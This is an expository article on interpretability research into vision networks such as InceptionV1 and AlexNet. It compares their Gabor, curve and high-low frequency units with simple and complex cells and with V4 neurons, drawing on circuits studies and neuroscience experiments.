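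| Shift of the grating | One filter, ReLU(a) | One pair, \|a\| | Two pairs, \|a\| + \|b\| | Energy model, √(a² + b²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 90° | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 135° | 0 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 180° | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One pair removes the effect of polarity, meaning which side is light and which is dark. It responds equally at 0 and 180 degrees, where the light and dark stripes have swapped places. But it does not respond at all at 90 degrees, so one pair alone does not tolerate every change of position. The second pair responds most strongly where the first does not respond, which keeps the total between 1 and 1.41. Four pairs spaced an eighth of a cycle apart would reduce the variation to about 8 per cent.

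The last column shows the energy model, which Edward Adelson and James Bergen published in 1985 and which became the classical description of a complex cell. It squares the outputs of two Gabor filters a quarter-cycle apart and adds them. The table takes the square root to put the result on the same scale as the other columns. Since cos² δ + sin² δ = 1, the response is constant. InceptionV1 has no squaring step here, so a complex Gabor unit can approach a constant response only by adding more pairs.

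### Pooling over phase and pooling over position

Hubel and Wiesel's scheme achieved the same tolerance differently. In the diagram in their 1962 paper, the simple cells that feed a complex cell all have the excitatory region on the left and the inhibitory region on the right, and their fields are staggered across the retina. A conv2d1 filter covers only one position, so it combines filters with different phases at that position rather than staggered copies of one filter. The two methods are nearly equivalent for a grating, because moving a filter by a quarter of a wavelength has almost the same effect as changing its phase by 90 degrees. For a single edge, however, staggered fields can extend the tolerance over a wide region, while phase pooling works only within the small window that the filters share.

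Staggering does occur in InceptionV1, in the max-pooling step between the two layers. conv2d0 computes its sums at every second pixel, and the pooling step keeps the largest value in each three-by-three neighbourhood. Each channel therefore passes on its strongest response from a patch eleven pixels wide, whereas a single filter covers seven.

For a grating with a wavelength of eight pixels, two pixels are a quarter of a cycle. If we ignore the biases and a normalization step between the layers, one filter alone gives 1, 0.71, 1, 0.71 and 0 after pooling at the five shifts in the table. It now gives no response only at 180 degrees, where the polarity is reversed. Adding its partner gives 1, 1.41 and 2 at the first three shifts, so the combined response is uneven but never zero.

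In this example, the built-in pooling provides most of the tolerance to position, and the learned weights provide the tolerance to polarity. The second claim is therefore correct about the mechanism, since units that detect similar things do feed a more tolerant unit. But the network did not need to learn to pool over position, because that pooling was built in, and Hubel and Wiesel's diagram does not include the pairing of opposite polarities that it did learn.

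Researchers identified these units mainly from weights, feature visualizations and photographs. A physiologist would also want to drift a grating across the field and measure how steady the response is. How real complex cells combine their inputs is also less certain than the energy model suggests. In HMAX they take a maximum, so two bars flashed together should excite a cell about as much as the more effective bar does alone. In 1978 Movshon, Thompson and Tolhurst found that a second bar changed the response by an amount that depended on its distance from the first, and that this pattern resembled the strips of a simple cell's receptive field. The result favours models that sum light through Gabor-like filters before discarding the sign, as the energy model and the complex Gabor units do.

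### Why the first layer resembles V1

Training on photographs produces Gabor-like filters even when the method has little in common with either the cortex or an image classifier. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of patterns B that could rebuild small patches of natural images while using only a few patterns for each patch. They minimized

E = Σ [I(x) − Σ c(i) · B(i, x)]² + β Σ S(c(i))

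The first sum runs over the pixels x and measures how badly the patterns, in the amounts c(i), reproduce the patch I. The second is a penalty that favours a few large amounts over many small ones, and β sets its weight. This method is called sparse coding. The learned patterns were local, oriented and limited to a narrow range of stripe widths, like the fields of simple cells. Most of a natural image varies smoothly, with occasional sharp borders, and one oriented pattern in the right place describes a piece of border that would otherwise take many separate pixels. In 1997, Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski obtained similar filters by making the filters' outputs as statistically independent as possible.

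Neither method used labels or later layers, so the statistics of natural images are enough to explain Gabor-like filters in a network, and perhaps in V1 too. Gabor filters in the first layer are therefore weak evidence that the rest of a network resembles the cortex, since they would probably appear whether or not it did.

Units much like complex cells can also arise from more than one kind of training. Several groups have obtained them by training a model on sequences of natural images to produce outputs that change slowly over time, while InceptionV1 learned its complex Gabor units from labeled still photographs.

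The match depends on the images and on filter size. *Are Gabor Kernels Optimal for Iris Recognition?* (2020) describes filters trained on pictures of irises. Filters of 9 by 15 pixels became plain edge detectors, those of 9 by 27 became blob detectors, and only those of 9 by 51 had some properties of Gabor filters. Filters that started as Gabor functions ended up similar to those that started from random weights, so training moved them away from the Gabor shape.

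### Colour units and recurring filter shapes

The hierarchical picture mostly leaves out colour, which can dominate a first layer. DeepCluster, which trains a network without labels by having it predict groups formed from its own outputs, is an extreme case. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) reports that most first-layer filters captured only colour when the network was trained on ordinary colour images. When a fixed Sobel filter, which measures changes in brightness, processed the images first, the network learned edge detectors instead. Training on photographs of everyday scenes therefore does not guarantee a first layer made up mostly of edge detectors.

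In InceptionV1, colour units continue into later layers alongside the edge detectors. conv2d1 has colour-contrast units that tolerate more variation, and conv2d2 has units that compare the colour at the centre of their field with the colour around it. mixed3a has units that detect the absence of colour. Almost all the large weights into one such unit are negative and come from colour detectors, so any colour suppresses it. This unit combines earlier features, as the third claim requires, but those features have nothing to do with shape. Hubel and Wiesel, by contrast, found clear colour selectivity in only a small minority of the complex cells they recorded in monkeys.

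Networks with depthwise separable layers, a newer kind of layer, depart from the expected order in another way. These layers first apply one small filter to each channel separately, rather than applying each filter to all the channels at once, and then mix the channels at each position. Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, collected more than a million of these small filters for each of two filter sizes. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, to reduce each filter to a single number. Similar filters received similar numbers, and they labelled the resulting groups by eye.

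With 7-by-7 filters, ten shapes accounted for 97 per cent of the filters in one version of ConvNeXt V2, a network of this type, and for 57 per cent in ConvMixer, the poorest fit. The most common shapes were a spot with a surround of opposite sign and its reverse, which resemble the receptive fields of retinal ganglion cells. Shapes like edge detectors were less common, and those like bar detectors were rare. These shapes appeared at every depth. Crosses became more frequent near the end of ConvNeXt V2, and in its last layer almost all the filters that matched one of the ten shapes were crosses. Babaiee and colleagues could not explain the crosses, and a sum of two perpendicular Gaussian ridges reproduced them only approximately.

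Babaiee and colleagues left out the first layer of each network, an ordinary convolutional layer with Gabor-like filters. Oriented filters therefore come before centre-surround ones in these networks, roughly the reverse of the biological order. The comparison is limited because a depthwise filter deep in a network operates on a channel that may already represent something complicated, so a centre-surround filter there does not make its unit respond to spots of light. Ordinary convolutional layers showed no such recurring shapes beyond the early layers. Babaiee and colleagues also suggested that more accurate models have more filters that fit the groups, but their figures are mixed. In the smallest ConvNeXt V2, 97 per cent of the filters fit, compared with 82 per cent in the largest, which was more accurate and used the same training data.

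Later experiments suggest that the filters' exact shapes carry little of what a network learns. In *We Need Far Fewer Unique Filters Than We Thought* (2024), Babaiee and colleagues gave a network only eight depthwise filters and kept them fixed during training, and it lost very little accuracy on ImageNet. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters hypothesis"* (2025) reports that replacing the learned filters with Gaussian functions and their derivatives gave results almost as good as the original. Most of what these networks learn must be how to mix the channels, and the small filters' resemblance to receptive fields reveals little about that. In *The Master Key Filters Hypothesis*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues also found that even depthwise filters from the deepest layers work well on other image datasets.

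### Fixing the first layer to Gabor filters

Several experiments found that installing Gabor filters in the first layer before training helps networks cope with images unlike those they were trained on, even though a first layer trained without them also comes to resemble a set of Gabor filters.

VOneNet replaces a convolutional network's first layer with a fixed model of V1. According to *Perception of visual noise patterns depends on correlations produced in V1*, which adapts this model, half of the 512 channels are Gabor filters followed by rectification, as in simple cells. The other half square and add the outputs of two filters a quarter-cycle apart, as in the energy model. The model also adds random noise that increases with each unit's activity. VOneNets kept high accuracy on ImageNet and were considerably more robust than the networks they were based on, both to common corruptions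 such as blur and to adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool a network. The filters, the two cell types and the noise all contributed to this gain in robustness.

In *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation*, Evans, Malhotra and Bowers (2021) added fixed banks of filters, including Gabor filters, to standard networks. This raised accuracy on new kinds of test image by around 20 to 35 per cent and made the networks more tolerant of noise.

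*Prewired static visual receptive fields for environment-agnostic perception* (Kang, Baek and Paik, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of fixed and trained filters. Kang and colleagues put fixed Gabor filters in the first layer of AlexNet and used images of seven classes, such as dogs and elephants, in four styles: photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. According to Freeman's commentary, the network with fixed Gabor filters recognized sketches well after training on photographs, while conventional networks did poorly. Other fixed filters helped less, as did Gabor filters that kept changing during training. With fixed Gabor filters, about six dimensions captured most of the variation in the first layer's responses, compared with about nine in a conventional network. Kang and colleagues argued that this simpler representation reduces overfitting, the tendency to learn details peculiar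 to the training images.

Fixed Gabor filters did better than trainable ones, which suggests that a conventional first layer adapts too closely to its training images, even though it looks like V1. These experiments do not show that robustness has to begin in the first layer. *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses to challenging images* compared the weights of a 19-layer network before and after training on noisy images. The training made the network more robust and changed layers 2 to 17, but it hardly changed the first layer.

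### Two classes of cell, or a continuum

Physiologists have disputed for decades whether simple and complex cells are two distinct kinds, as the comparison with InceptionV1 assumes. Hubel and Wiesel sorted cells by mapping their receptive fields and gave no numerical test. Other laboratories then adopted criteria that could classify the same cell differently, including the overlap between regions that respond to light and to dark, the level of spontaneous activity and the response to random dots.

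The usual modern test is to drift a grating across the receptive field. F0 is the cell's average firing rate, and F1 is the size of the part of the response that rises and falls once per cycle of the grating. A cell counts as simple if F1/F0 is greater than 1. The ratio is π/2, or about 1.57, for an idealized Gabor filter with a ReLU, and 0 for the energy model. But it is also 0 for a single pair of opposite filters, because their combined response, |cos δ|, rises and falls twice per cycle. The test can therefore classify a unit as complex even though its response falls to zero twice per cycle.

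The distribution of the ratio across V1 cells has two peaks. In 2002 Ferenc Mechler and Dario Ringach argued that these peaks could arise from a continuum of cells rather than two classes with different wiring, because a cell fires only when its voltage exceeds a threshold. Suppose the voltage varies as 1 + cos δ, which gives a ratio of 1. If the cell fires in proportion to the voltage above 1, the threshold removes the lower half of the wave and the ratio of the firing rate rises to 1.57, so a cell whose input lies on the border between simple and complex appears clearly simple.

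In 2004, researchers who recorded the voltage inside cat V1 cells found a single broad peak in the input and two peaks only in the firing. This supported Mechler and Ringach's explanation of the two peaks, but it did not show that simple and complex cells receive the same kinds of connection. In *Hidden Complexity of Synaptic Receptive Fields in Cat V1*, Fournier, Monier and colleagues still considered it an open question whether the inputs fall into two classes. Even if the cells vary continuously, the concentration of simple cells near layer IV in monkeys still suggests some order of processing. The two types also don't cover everything V1 cells do. AZoLifeSciences' *Newly Discovered Neurons Respond to Complex Spatial Frequencies* (2026) reports mouse cells with two-part receptive fields that respond to differences in texture.

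InceptionV1 cannot settle the dispute, since engineers chose the layered design that puts its simple and complex Gabor units in separate layers. In conv2d1, the Circuits researchers also found "Gabor-like" units that are less selective for a single orientation.

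## Curve detectors

A unit that responds to an edge at one angle covers only a short stretch of a contour. If later features combine earlier ones, some units within the next layer or two should join these stretches into a longer shape, and a curve is about the simplest such shape. InceptionV1 has units that respond to curves. The Circuits researchers expected to understand ten of them in a week but spent months on them.

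Olah and colleagues focused on curves because they lie between features that most researchers accept, such as edges, and features that many doubt, such as ears, cars and faces. Curves also suit experiments because they are easy to draw to specification and the units that detect them are only a few layers from the pixels. Curves provide stronger evidence for the hierarchical picture than any other feature beyond the first layers, but this is partly because they are so easy to test.

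### Ten units, one curve at ten angles

The ten units are in mixed3b, the fifth layer. Each responds to a curved line or boundary with a radius of around 60 pixels that bends in a particular direction. One might respond to an arch, and another to the same arch tipped to the right. Together the units have to cover 360 degrees, because an arch looks the same only after a full turn, while a straight line looks the same after half a turn.

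When identifying curve detectors, Olah and colleagues excluded units for circles, spirals and S-shapes, which use curves as components, and units for straight lines or sharp corners.

It is fairly easy to show that a curve is present when one of these units responds strongly. The Circuits researchers also wanted to establish that the curve itself causes the response, that its radius, colour and texture matter little, that the units have no second function, and that together they cover every angle. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments, four about what the units respond to and three about the weights.

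### Evidence from optimized images and photographs

The first argument that these units detect curves comes from feature visualization. When the researchers optimized images to excite the units, they always got curves, even with the diversity term. Optimization adds only what raises the response, so the units can't be detecting something else that merely accompanies curves in photographs. They are also unlikely to respond about equally to two unrelated things, because the diversity term would probably have revealed the other one. However, the test covers only extreme responses.

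The second argument, from dataset examples, addresses this gap. Photographs that strongly excite a curve unit reliably contain a curve at the expected angle, and those that moderately excite it tend to contain a less perfect curve or one at a slightly wrong angle. This counts against the possibility that the unit responds most strongly to curves but most of its activity comes from something else.

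The researchers examined this most closely in unit 379 of mixed3b (3b:379). Before the ReLU, the unit's activation averages about −200 across ImageNet and is positive in only 11 per cent of cases. Positive activations become exponentially rarer as they get larger. Images that produce activations near zero mostly show straight lines or contain no arcs. The most strongly negative activations come from curves rotated more than 45 degrees away from the unit's preferred orientation.

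Many of the photographs that excite 3b:379 most are of clocks, but the unit seems to respond to the curves in them rather than to clocks as such. To find out which part of a photograph mattered, the researchers multiplied each response in the previous layer, mixed3a, by the weight that connects it to 3b:379, which gives that input's contribution. They then optimized an image to excite the mixed3a units in proportion to their contributions. The resulting pictures of what had driven 3b:379 up or down showed curves.

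Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had excited the unit. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves (too flat, interrupted by an angle or slightly rotated), images with no curve, and curves more than 45 degrees from the unit's angle. The sample contained a fixed number of images from each band of response strength, so the rare strong responses were well represented. The labels closely matched the responses, with strong responses coming from curves and weaker ones increasingly from the other groups.

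Strong responses are so rare, however, that most of the images Cammarata would call curves produce a weak response or none. The researchers did not publish a precision-recall curve, the usual way to score a detector, because they thought labelling errors among the huge number of weak cases would dominate it. The study is therefore better evidence that a strong response indicates a curve than that a curve will produce a strong response.

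The researchers instead weighted each response by its size, so a response of 20 that occurs fifty times counts as much as a response of 1,000 that occurs once. The total over the dataset gives the unit's expected activation, a rough measure of how much it passes on to later layers. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of this total.

The other 45 per cent came from images that Cammarata had put in the other two groups. The researchers attributed this share to labelling errors and to noisy images that wrongly activated the unit. Labelling errors are plausible, since after hundreds of images Cammarata began to see afterimages of curves and could no longer tell whether a faint one was real. When the researchers visualized the inputs that had activated the unit, many of the images without a labelled curve turned out to contain a subtle one. But this check is not wholly independent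 of the claim, because the visualizations are built from mixed3a units. Many of those that connect strongly to 3b:379 detect curves and lines themselves, so the visualizations will tend to contain curves. Labels from several people outside the project would have been better evidence.

### Drawn curves, angles and rotated photographs

The third argument uses synthetic examples. The researchers drew curves on plain backgrounds and varied the angle and radius. The units responded near the expected angle and tolerated a wide range of radii. Some drawings produced responses up to 24 standard deviations above the average for the dataset. Changing the colour of a curve or filling it in made little difference. Since the drawings contained no clocks, wheels or fur, these results show that the units do not need any particular object or texture to respond.

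Tight curves excited a unit over a wider range of angles than shallow curves did. A tight curve turns through more directions over the same distance, so it is more likely to include a piece at an angle that excites the unit. A straight edge, which can be treated as a curve of infinite radius, excited the units slightly within a narrow range of angles.

Curve detectors respond partially to a piece of the right contour and much more to the full curve. Because the units also respond to straight edges, the researchers tested whether they detect any shape with a contour running in the right direction, using drawings of two straight lines that meet at a corner. A unit responded somewhat whenever either line ran along its preferred curve, and most when the corner as a whole came closest to that curve. When the researchers rounded the corner step by step, the response grew at each step.

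In the drawings, changes in angle or radius that a person can barely see sometimes changed the response by several standard deviations. The same fragility appears as early as the Gabor units in conv2d1. A smooth tuning curve describes a unit's average behavior, so two nearly identical drawings can still produce different responses. The researchers varied only angle and radius, and they suspected that unrestricted changes to the pixels would alter the response even more.

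The fourth argument, joint tuning, considers the ten units together. The researchers rotated photographs that excited one unit. Its response rose and fell in a bell shape around its best angle, and as it faded, the unit for the next angle began to respond. This rules out ten unrelated units that each happen to respond to curves, because the same photograph excites one unit after another as it turns.

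### How the weights assemble a curve

The fifth argument concerns how the network builds the feature. Curve units draw mainly on simpler curve units and line units in the previous layer. The researchers traced the chain back to the pixels and found that Gabor filters feed units for rough lines, which feed units for cleaner lines and early curves, which combine into the curve units of mixed3b.

Curve detection develops gradually along this chain. The third layer, conv2d2, already has units for small concentric curves, which are several arcs nested inside one another. The researchers think these units help later ones respond to curves of different radii. Units in mixed3a detect single curves, but they also respond weakly to the same curve rotated by 180 degrees. The researchers call this weak response an echo, and the mixed3b units don't have it.

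A five-by-five grid of weights, one for each position, connects each early curve unit in mixed3a to each curve unit in mixed3b. When the two units have the same orientation, the positive weights form the shape of the curve, and the weights around them are zero or slightly negative. The later unit therefore responds when the early unit is active at successive points along the curve. If the early unit has the opposite orientation, the weights along that path are negative.

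The following grid, with made-up numbers, connects an early arch unit to a later arch unit.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| Row 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an early cup unit, which detects an upside-down arch, has a weight of −2 in the five cells where the arch unit has +2, and zero everywhere else.

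An arch that follows the positive cells might drive the early arch unit to 1 at the three positions in row 2 and to 0.5 at the two ends, where the contour slopes. The sum is 3 × 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.

A straight line along row 2 weakly excites both early units, say to 0.3 at every position. The arch unit contributes 3 × 2 × 0.3 = 1.8 and the cup unit contributes −1.8, so they cancel. This fits the response of 3b:379 to photographs of straight lines, which is near zero.

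When the lowest part of a cup runs along row 2, the cup unit has an activation of 1 at three positions where its weight is negative, which contributes −6. If the early arch unit had an echo of 0.2 at those three positions, it would add only 1.2. This kind of inhibition could explain why the echoes disappear between mixed3a and mixed3b.

An arch one row too low falls on the −1 weights and gives −4. The network still detects it, because the same weights apply at every position and the copy of the unit centred one row lower responds fully.

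The real circuit has many more inputs, including line units and early curve units at intermediate angles. An early unit tilted slightly to one side has larger weights on the side of the curve where it fits better. The pattern of weights rotates with the angle from one curve unit to the next, so an explanation of one unit largely applies to the other nine.

This is close to what the stronger form of the hierarchical picture's third claim predicts, since a person can identify the earlier features and the weights place them where the geometry requires. Psychophysicists have proposed a similar arrangement for human vision, with receptive fields lined up along a curve. But Hubel and Wiesel's schemes for simple and complex cells relied on excitatory inputs, whereas much of this unit's selectivity comes from inhibition by opposed curves.

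The weights also provide evidence about whether the units have a hidden second function. Olah and colleagues saw nothing in them that suggested another cause of strong responses, though they did find many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. Their published grids of weights simplify the network slightly. InceptionV1 compresses the channels before applying the five-by-five filter, and Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together, ignoring a ReLU in between.

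### Later uses and a hand-written copy

The sixth argument is based on the units that receive input from the curve detectors. In the next layer, mixed4a, these include detectors for circles, spirals and surfaces that curve in three dimensions, and they use the curves in the expected positions. This makes it unlikely that the response to curves is an accident with no effect on the rest of the network. The argument does not measure how much the network's final classification depends on curves, and it is only as reliable as the labels given to the later units.

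Units in mixed4a are harder to name. Unit 406 looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also has some puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs suggest that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so "tilted circle detector" describes it better than "curve detector". The researchers acknowledged that whether to label a unit in this layer as detecting an abstract shape or a real object is partly a matter of judgement.

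The last argument comes from artificial curve detectors. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built them from the principles they had found in the trained network, and one of the researchers set the weights by hand without copying the learned ones. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021), Olah put the largest circuit that researchers had carefully understood at 50,000 parameters, about the size of the hand-written one.

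Cammarata and colleagues showed the same drawn curves to the hand-written and the learned units. The responses of the hand-written units approximated those of the learned units across a range of radii and angles. This is evidence that the explanation is correct and not just plausible, because a mistaken account of how lines combine into curves would probably not have produced working detectors.

Unlike the learned units, the copy was not robust to the variation in colour and texture found in photographs. The hand-written weights therefore capture how InceptionV1 detects the geometry of a curve, but leave out much of how it ignores the curve's other properties. The comparison used drawings that vary in angle and radius, the two properties the circuit was built to handle, so close agreement on those drawings could not reveal a second function in the learned units.

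### Missing angles and double curves

The ten units do not cover the circle evenly. When the researchers plotted the units' responses by angle, they found two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. This is partly because mixed3b also has "double curve" units, which respond to curves at two very different angles and fill some of the gaps. These units do not fit well with the claim that one unit stands for one feature, because no single curve describes what each one detects.

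Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for the missing angles with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ f(i) · d(i)

Here x lists all the units' responses at one image position, and b is a constant. Each d(i) is a fixed pattern across the units, and f(i) is the strength of that pattern at this position. A feature can be one unit or a combination of several, so the method can find curve detectors that no single unit represents. Gorton trained it on the branch of mixed3b with five-by-five filters, where earlier work had found the curve units concentrated, and allowed eight times as many features as the branch has units.

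Gorton then tested the features on drawn curves, the same way the Circuits researchers had tested the units. Some features closely matched the known curve units. Others filled several of the gaps by responding to curves at angles where no unit did. This fits superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units.

The autoencoder split one double curve unit (number 359 in Gorton's text, 349 in a caption) mainly into three features. Two were ordinary curve detectors, one for each angle, and the third was another double curve detector. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a heavier penalty on feature activity. As the penalty increased, the maximum response of the double curve detector fell and those of the two ordinary curve detectors rose.

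This trend supports the view that the unit carries two separate features, but the result depends on a setting that the researcher chooses. A method that penalizes activity may also favour a clean split that the network does not use. Gorton described the paper as a very early report and offered examples rather than a systematic survey. If the new curve features are genuine, the family of features covers the circle more completely than the original study found. Counting individual units would then miss some of the curves that the layer can detect, even in this well-studied case.

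### Curve units in other networks

Olah and colleagues reported curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully. They showed examples from InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, which are all convolutional but differ considerably in layout and depth. Olah and colleagues also found some of the same low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet.

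In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah repeated that curve detectors exist in every vision model his team had looked at. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said the early layers of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, contain many of the same features as other vision models.

Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality, the claim that the same features and circuits form in different networks, "anecdotal". They had not compared the networks systematically, and they noted that two units can give highly correlated responses while detecting different things. To make a stronger case, researchers would test the curve units of each network as thoroughly as those of InceptionV1, then check whether the same pattern of weights connects them to earlier curves and lines.

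In many of these models, curve detectors respond slightly more when short lines stand perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The Circuits researchers call this effect combing. It also occurs in line detectors and in models trained on Places365. The hierarchical picture did not predict it.

The researchers considered several explanations for combing without settling on one. Many curves in photographs have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. Combing might also help the network use curve units to detect fur. Perpendicular lines might count as a strong contrast with the curve, much as opposed curves inhibit the unit. Or combing could be a side effect of a convenient way to build the circuit, with no use of its own.

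Combing may have a parallel in the brain. Neuroscientists used a process similar to feature visualization to optimize images for a neuron in a macaque's V4, and one of the most effective images was a circular shape with lines sticking out of it. The Circuits researchers reasonably called this weak evidence, because it concerns one neuron and the experiment wasn't designed to test for combing.

### Comparison with area V4

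Physiologists studied curvature in V4, an intermediate area between V1 and IT, long before anyone looked for it in networks. Many V4 neurons respond to a boundary that bends in a certain way at a certain place on an object's outline, such as a sharp point at the upper left. *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* (Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair, 2018) tested whether AlexNet has units like this. It used 362 images from an earlier V4 study, showing 51 simple closed shapes at up to eight rotations each.

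For each of the network's 22,096 distinct units they fitted a model that V4 researchers use, the angular position and curvature model. It scores a point on the outline by its curvature c and its angle a around the centre of the shape:

R(c, a) = k · exp(−(c − μc)² / 2σc²) · exp(−(a − μa)² / 2σa²)

The score is highest when the curvature is close to μc and the angle is close to μa. The two σ values set how quickly the score falls off, and k is a scaling factor. A neuron that responds to sharp points at the upper left would have a large positive μc and a μa of about 135 degrees.

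Many AlexNet units fitted the model well. The best reached correlations of nearly 0.8 between predicted and actual responses, about the same as the best V4 neurons. In most layers the typical unit fitted slightly better than the typical V4 neuron, but a neuron's response to the same shape, unlike a unit's, varies from one presentation to the next. After Pospisil and colleagues corrected for this noise, the typical V4 neuron fitted better than the typical unit in any layer.

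Training was necessary for the close fits. In a copy of AlexNet with random weights, only about 14 per cent of units had a correlation above 0.5, and none fit as well as the best trained units. When Pospisil and colleagues shuffled each unit's responses among the shapes, almost all the correlations dropped below 0.07, so the model could not fit arbitrary responses.

A good fit to the model could still be misleading. Unit 113 in the second layer fitted well and appeared to respond to sharp points at the upper left. When Pospisil and colleagues moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, its overall response was still 87 per cent of its maximum, but the shapes that excited it were almost unrelated to the earlier ones. In photographs it responded to lines at one angle, whether or not they belonged to an object's outline. Some of the shapes with a point at the upper left had long edges at that angle.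 The shape preferences of V4 neurons change much less when the shapes move.

Only the last four of AlexNet's eight layers typically matched or exceeded V4 neurons in this tolerance to position. The untrained network had much less tolerance, despite the same pooling steps. This qualifies the claim that pooling similar units produces tolerance to position, because AlexNet also needed learned weights.

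The most V4-like unit was in the seventh layer, although a strict match between layers and cortical areas would put it in the middle of the network. It responded best to starfish and to upright ears like a rabbit's. Units in the third to fifth layers looked more like detectors for parts of an outline, such as the rounded lower edge of a dog's paw. In the final layers, units selective for the test shapes responded several times more strongly to photographs than to any of the shapes (more than eight times in the last layer), so the outline was only part of what drove them.

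Pospisil and colleagues also tried to predict the V4 recordings directly. The curvature model fit 56 of the 109 neurons better and the best-matching AlexNet unit fit the other 53 better, but for most neurons the difference was not statistically significant. A single unit from a network trained to classify photographs therefore predicted a V4 neuron's responses about as well as a model physiologists had designed for that purpose.

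These results do not show that InceptionV1's curve units correspond to V4 neurons. The V4 model describes where a bend lies on an object's outline, whereas a mixed3b curve unit responds to a curve of the right orientation regardless of the rest of the outline. Pospisil and colleagues also tested a different network. Comparing the circuits is harder still, because physiologists cannot read the weights into a V4 neuron. *Shape processing algorithms in V4 derived from neural network models*, a conference abstract, states that almost nothing is known about how V4 computes the shape and position of contour fragments from the signals of earlier areas. It analyses AlexNet to obtain hypotheses about that computation, with the aim of testing them through recordings in V4, V2 and V1.

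## High-low frequency detectors

High-low frequency detectors are units that respond where fine detail on one side of the receptive field meets a coarse or blurred pattern on the other. The Circuits researchers studied curve detectors because they expected a vision system to have them, but they did not expect the high-low frequency detectors they found in InceptionV1. The hierarchical picture gives no particular reason to look for such a feature. In 2026, neuroscientists described cells in the visual cortex of mice that resemble these detectors.

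### Fine detail beside a coarse pattern

Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles in a given distance. Feathers and small print have high spatial frequencies, while an out-of-focus background has only low ones. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss et al., 2021) describes fifteen units in mixed3a, the fourth layer of InceptionV1, that respond to a border at a particular angle with high frequencies on one side and low frequencies on the other. The researchers found these units while working systematically through the early layers. A search for familiar shapes would probably have missed them.

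Schubert and colleagues worried more broadly that circuits research might only ever explain features that people can guess in advance. They tested high-low frequency detectors in three of the ways that the Circuits researchers had tested curve detectors. The images they optimized for these units always showed a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, even when the objective included the diversity term.

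The photographs that activated one of the units most strongly were more varied. Many showed a textured object in focus against a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone, the head feathers of a hummingbird or the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick. The unit also responded to the brushed metal of an MP3 player beside its shiny screen, and to the text of a watermark. These units do not respond only to object boundaries, because frequency can also change where no object ends.

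For the third test, Schubert and colleagues drew artificial images in which a fine pattern meets a coarse one at a border. They varied the angle of the border and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each unit responded within a limited range of angles, and together the units covered the full circle. Curve detectors together cover almost all of it.

This is good evidence, though there is less of it than for curves. Schubert and colleagues published no blind labelling of photographs and no hand-written copy of the circuit. The detailed side of the optimized images also contains only greens and magentas, which a preference for fine detail does not explain. Schubert and colleagues tentatively attributed this to some of the units' inputs, which seem to respond slightly to bright versions of those colours.

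### Two groups of inputs with opposite signs

A unit's preference for one angle could arise in two ways. Units in the previous layer, conv2d2, might already respond to texture changes at particular angles, and mixed3a might refine those responses, much as early curve units feed later ones. Alternatively, the inputs might respond to fine or coarse texture regardless of angle, and the preference would come entirely from the spatial arrangement of the weights.

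The weights support the second explanation. Most of the strong weights into unit 110 of mixed3a come from two groups of conv2d2 units, one that responds to fine textures and one that responds to coarse textures. One group excites the unit on the left of its filter and inhibits it on the right, and the other does the reverse. The other high-low frequency detectors use the same two groups, with the arrangement rotated to a different angle.

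Schubert and colleagues checked this grouping with one-sided non-negative matrix factorization, which summarizes a large table of numbers as the sum of a few simple patterns. Each row c of the table W stands for a conv2d2 unit, each column j stands for one position in the filter of one detector, and each entry is a weight. With two patterns, the method looks for

W(c, j) ≈ A(c, 1) · S(1, j) + A(c, 2) · S(2, j)

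S(1, j) and S(2, j) are two spatial arrangements of weights, and A(c, 1) and A(c, 2) measure how strongly unit c follows each one. The ordinary method allows no negative numbers in A or S. The one-sided version allows them only in S, because inhibitory weights are negative.

Suppose three inputs have weights of (1, −1), (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.8, 0.8) at the left and right positions. The first two are 1 and 0.5 times the arrangement (1, −1), and the third is 0.8 times (−1, 1). If negative multiples were allowed, the third could be written as −0.8 times (1, −1), and one arrangement would cover all three inputs. Ruling out negative multiples keeps inputs with opposite effects in separate groups.

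Schubert and colleagues chose to extract two patterns, so finding two proves little. The two groups' responses are better evidence. When they optimized an image for each weighted group of conv2d2 units, one image showed a generic fine texture and the other a generic coarse one. They also showed both groups drawn patterns of a single frequency at many angles. One group responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, largely regardless of angle.

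InceptionV1's design may make the split look cleaner than it otherwise would. The network compresses conv2d2 into a few channels before applying the three-by-three filter, and this compression itself resembles a factorization. However, Schubert and colleagues recovered similar groups from networks without such a bottleneck.

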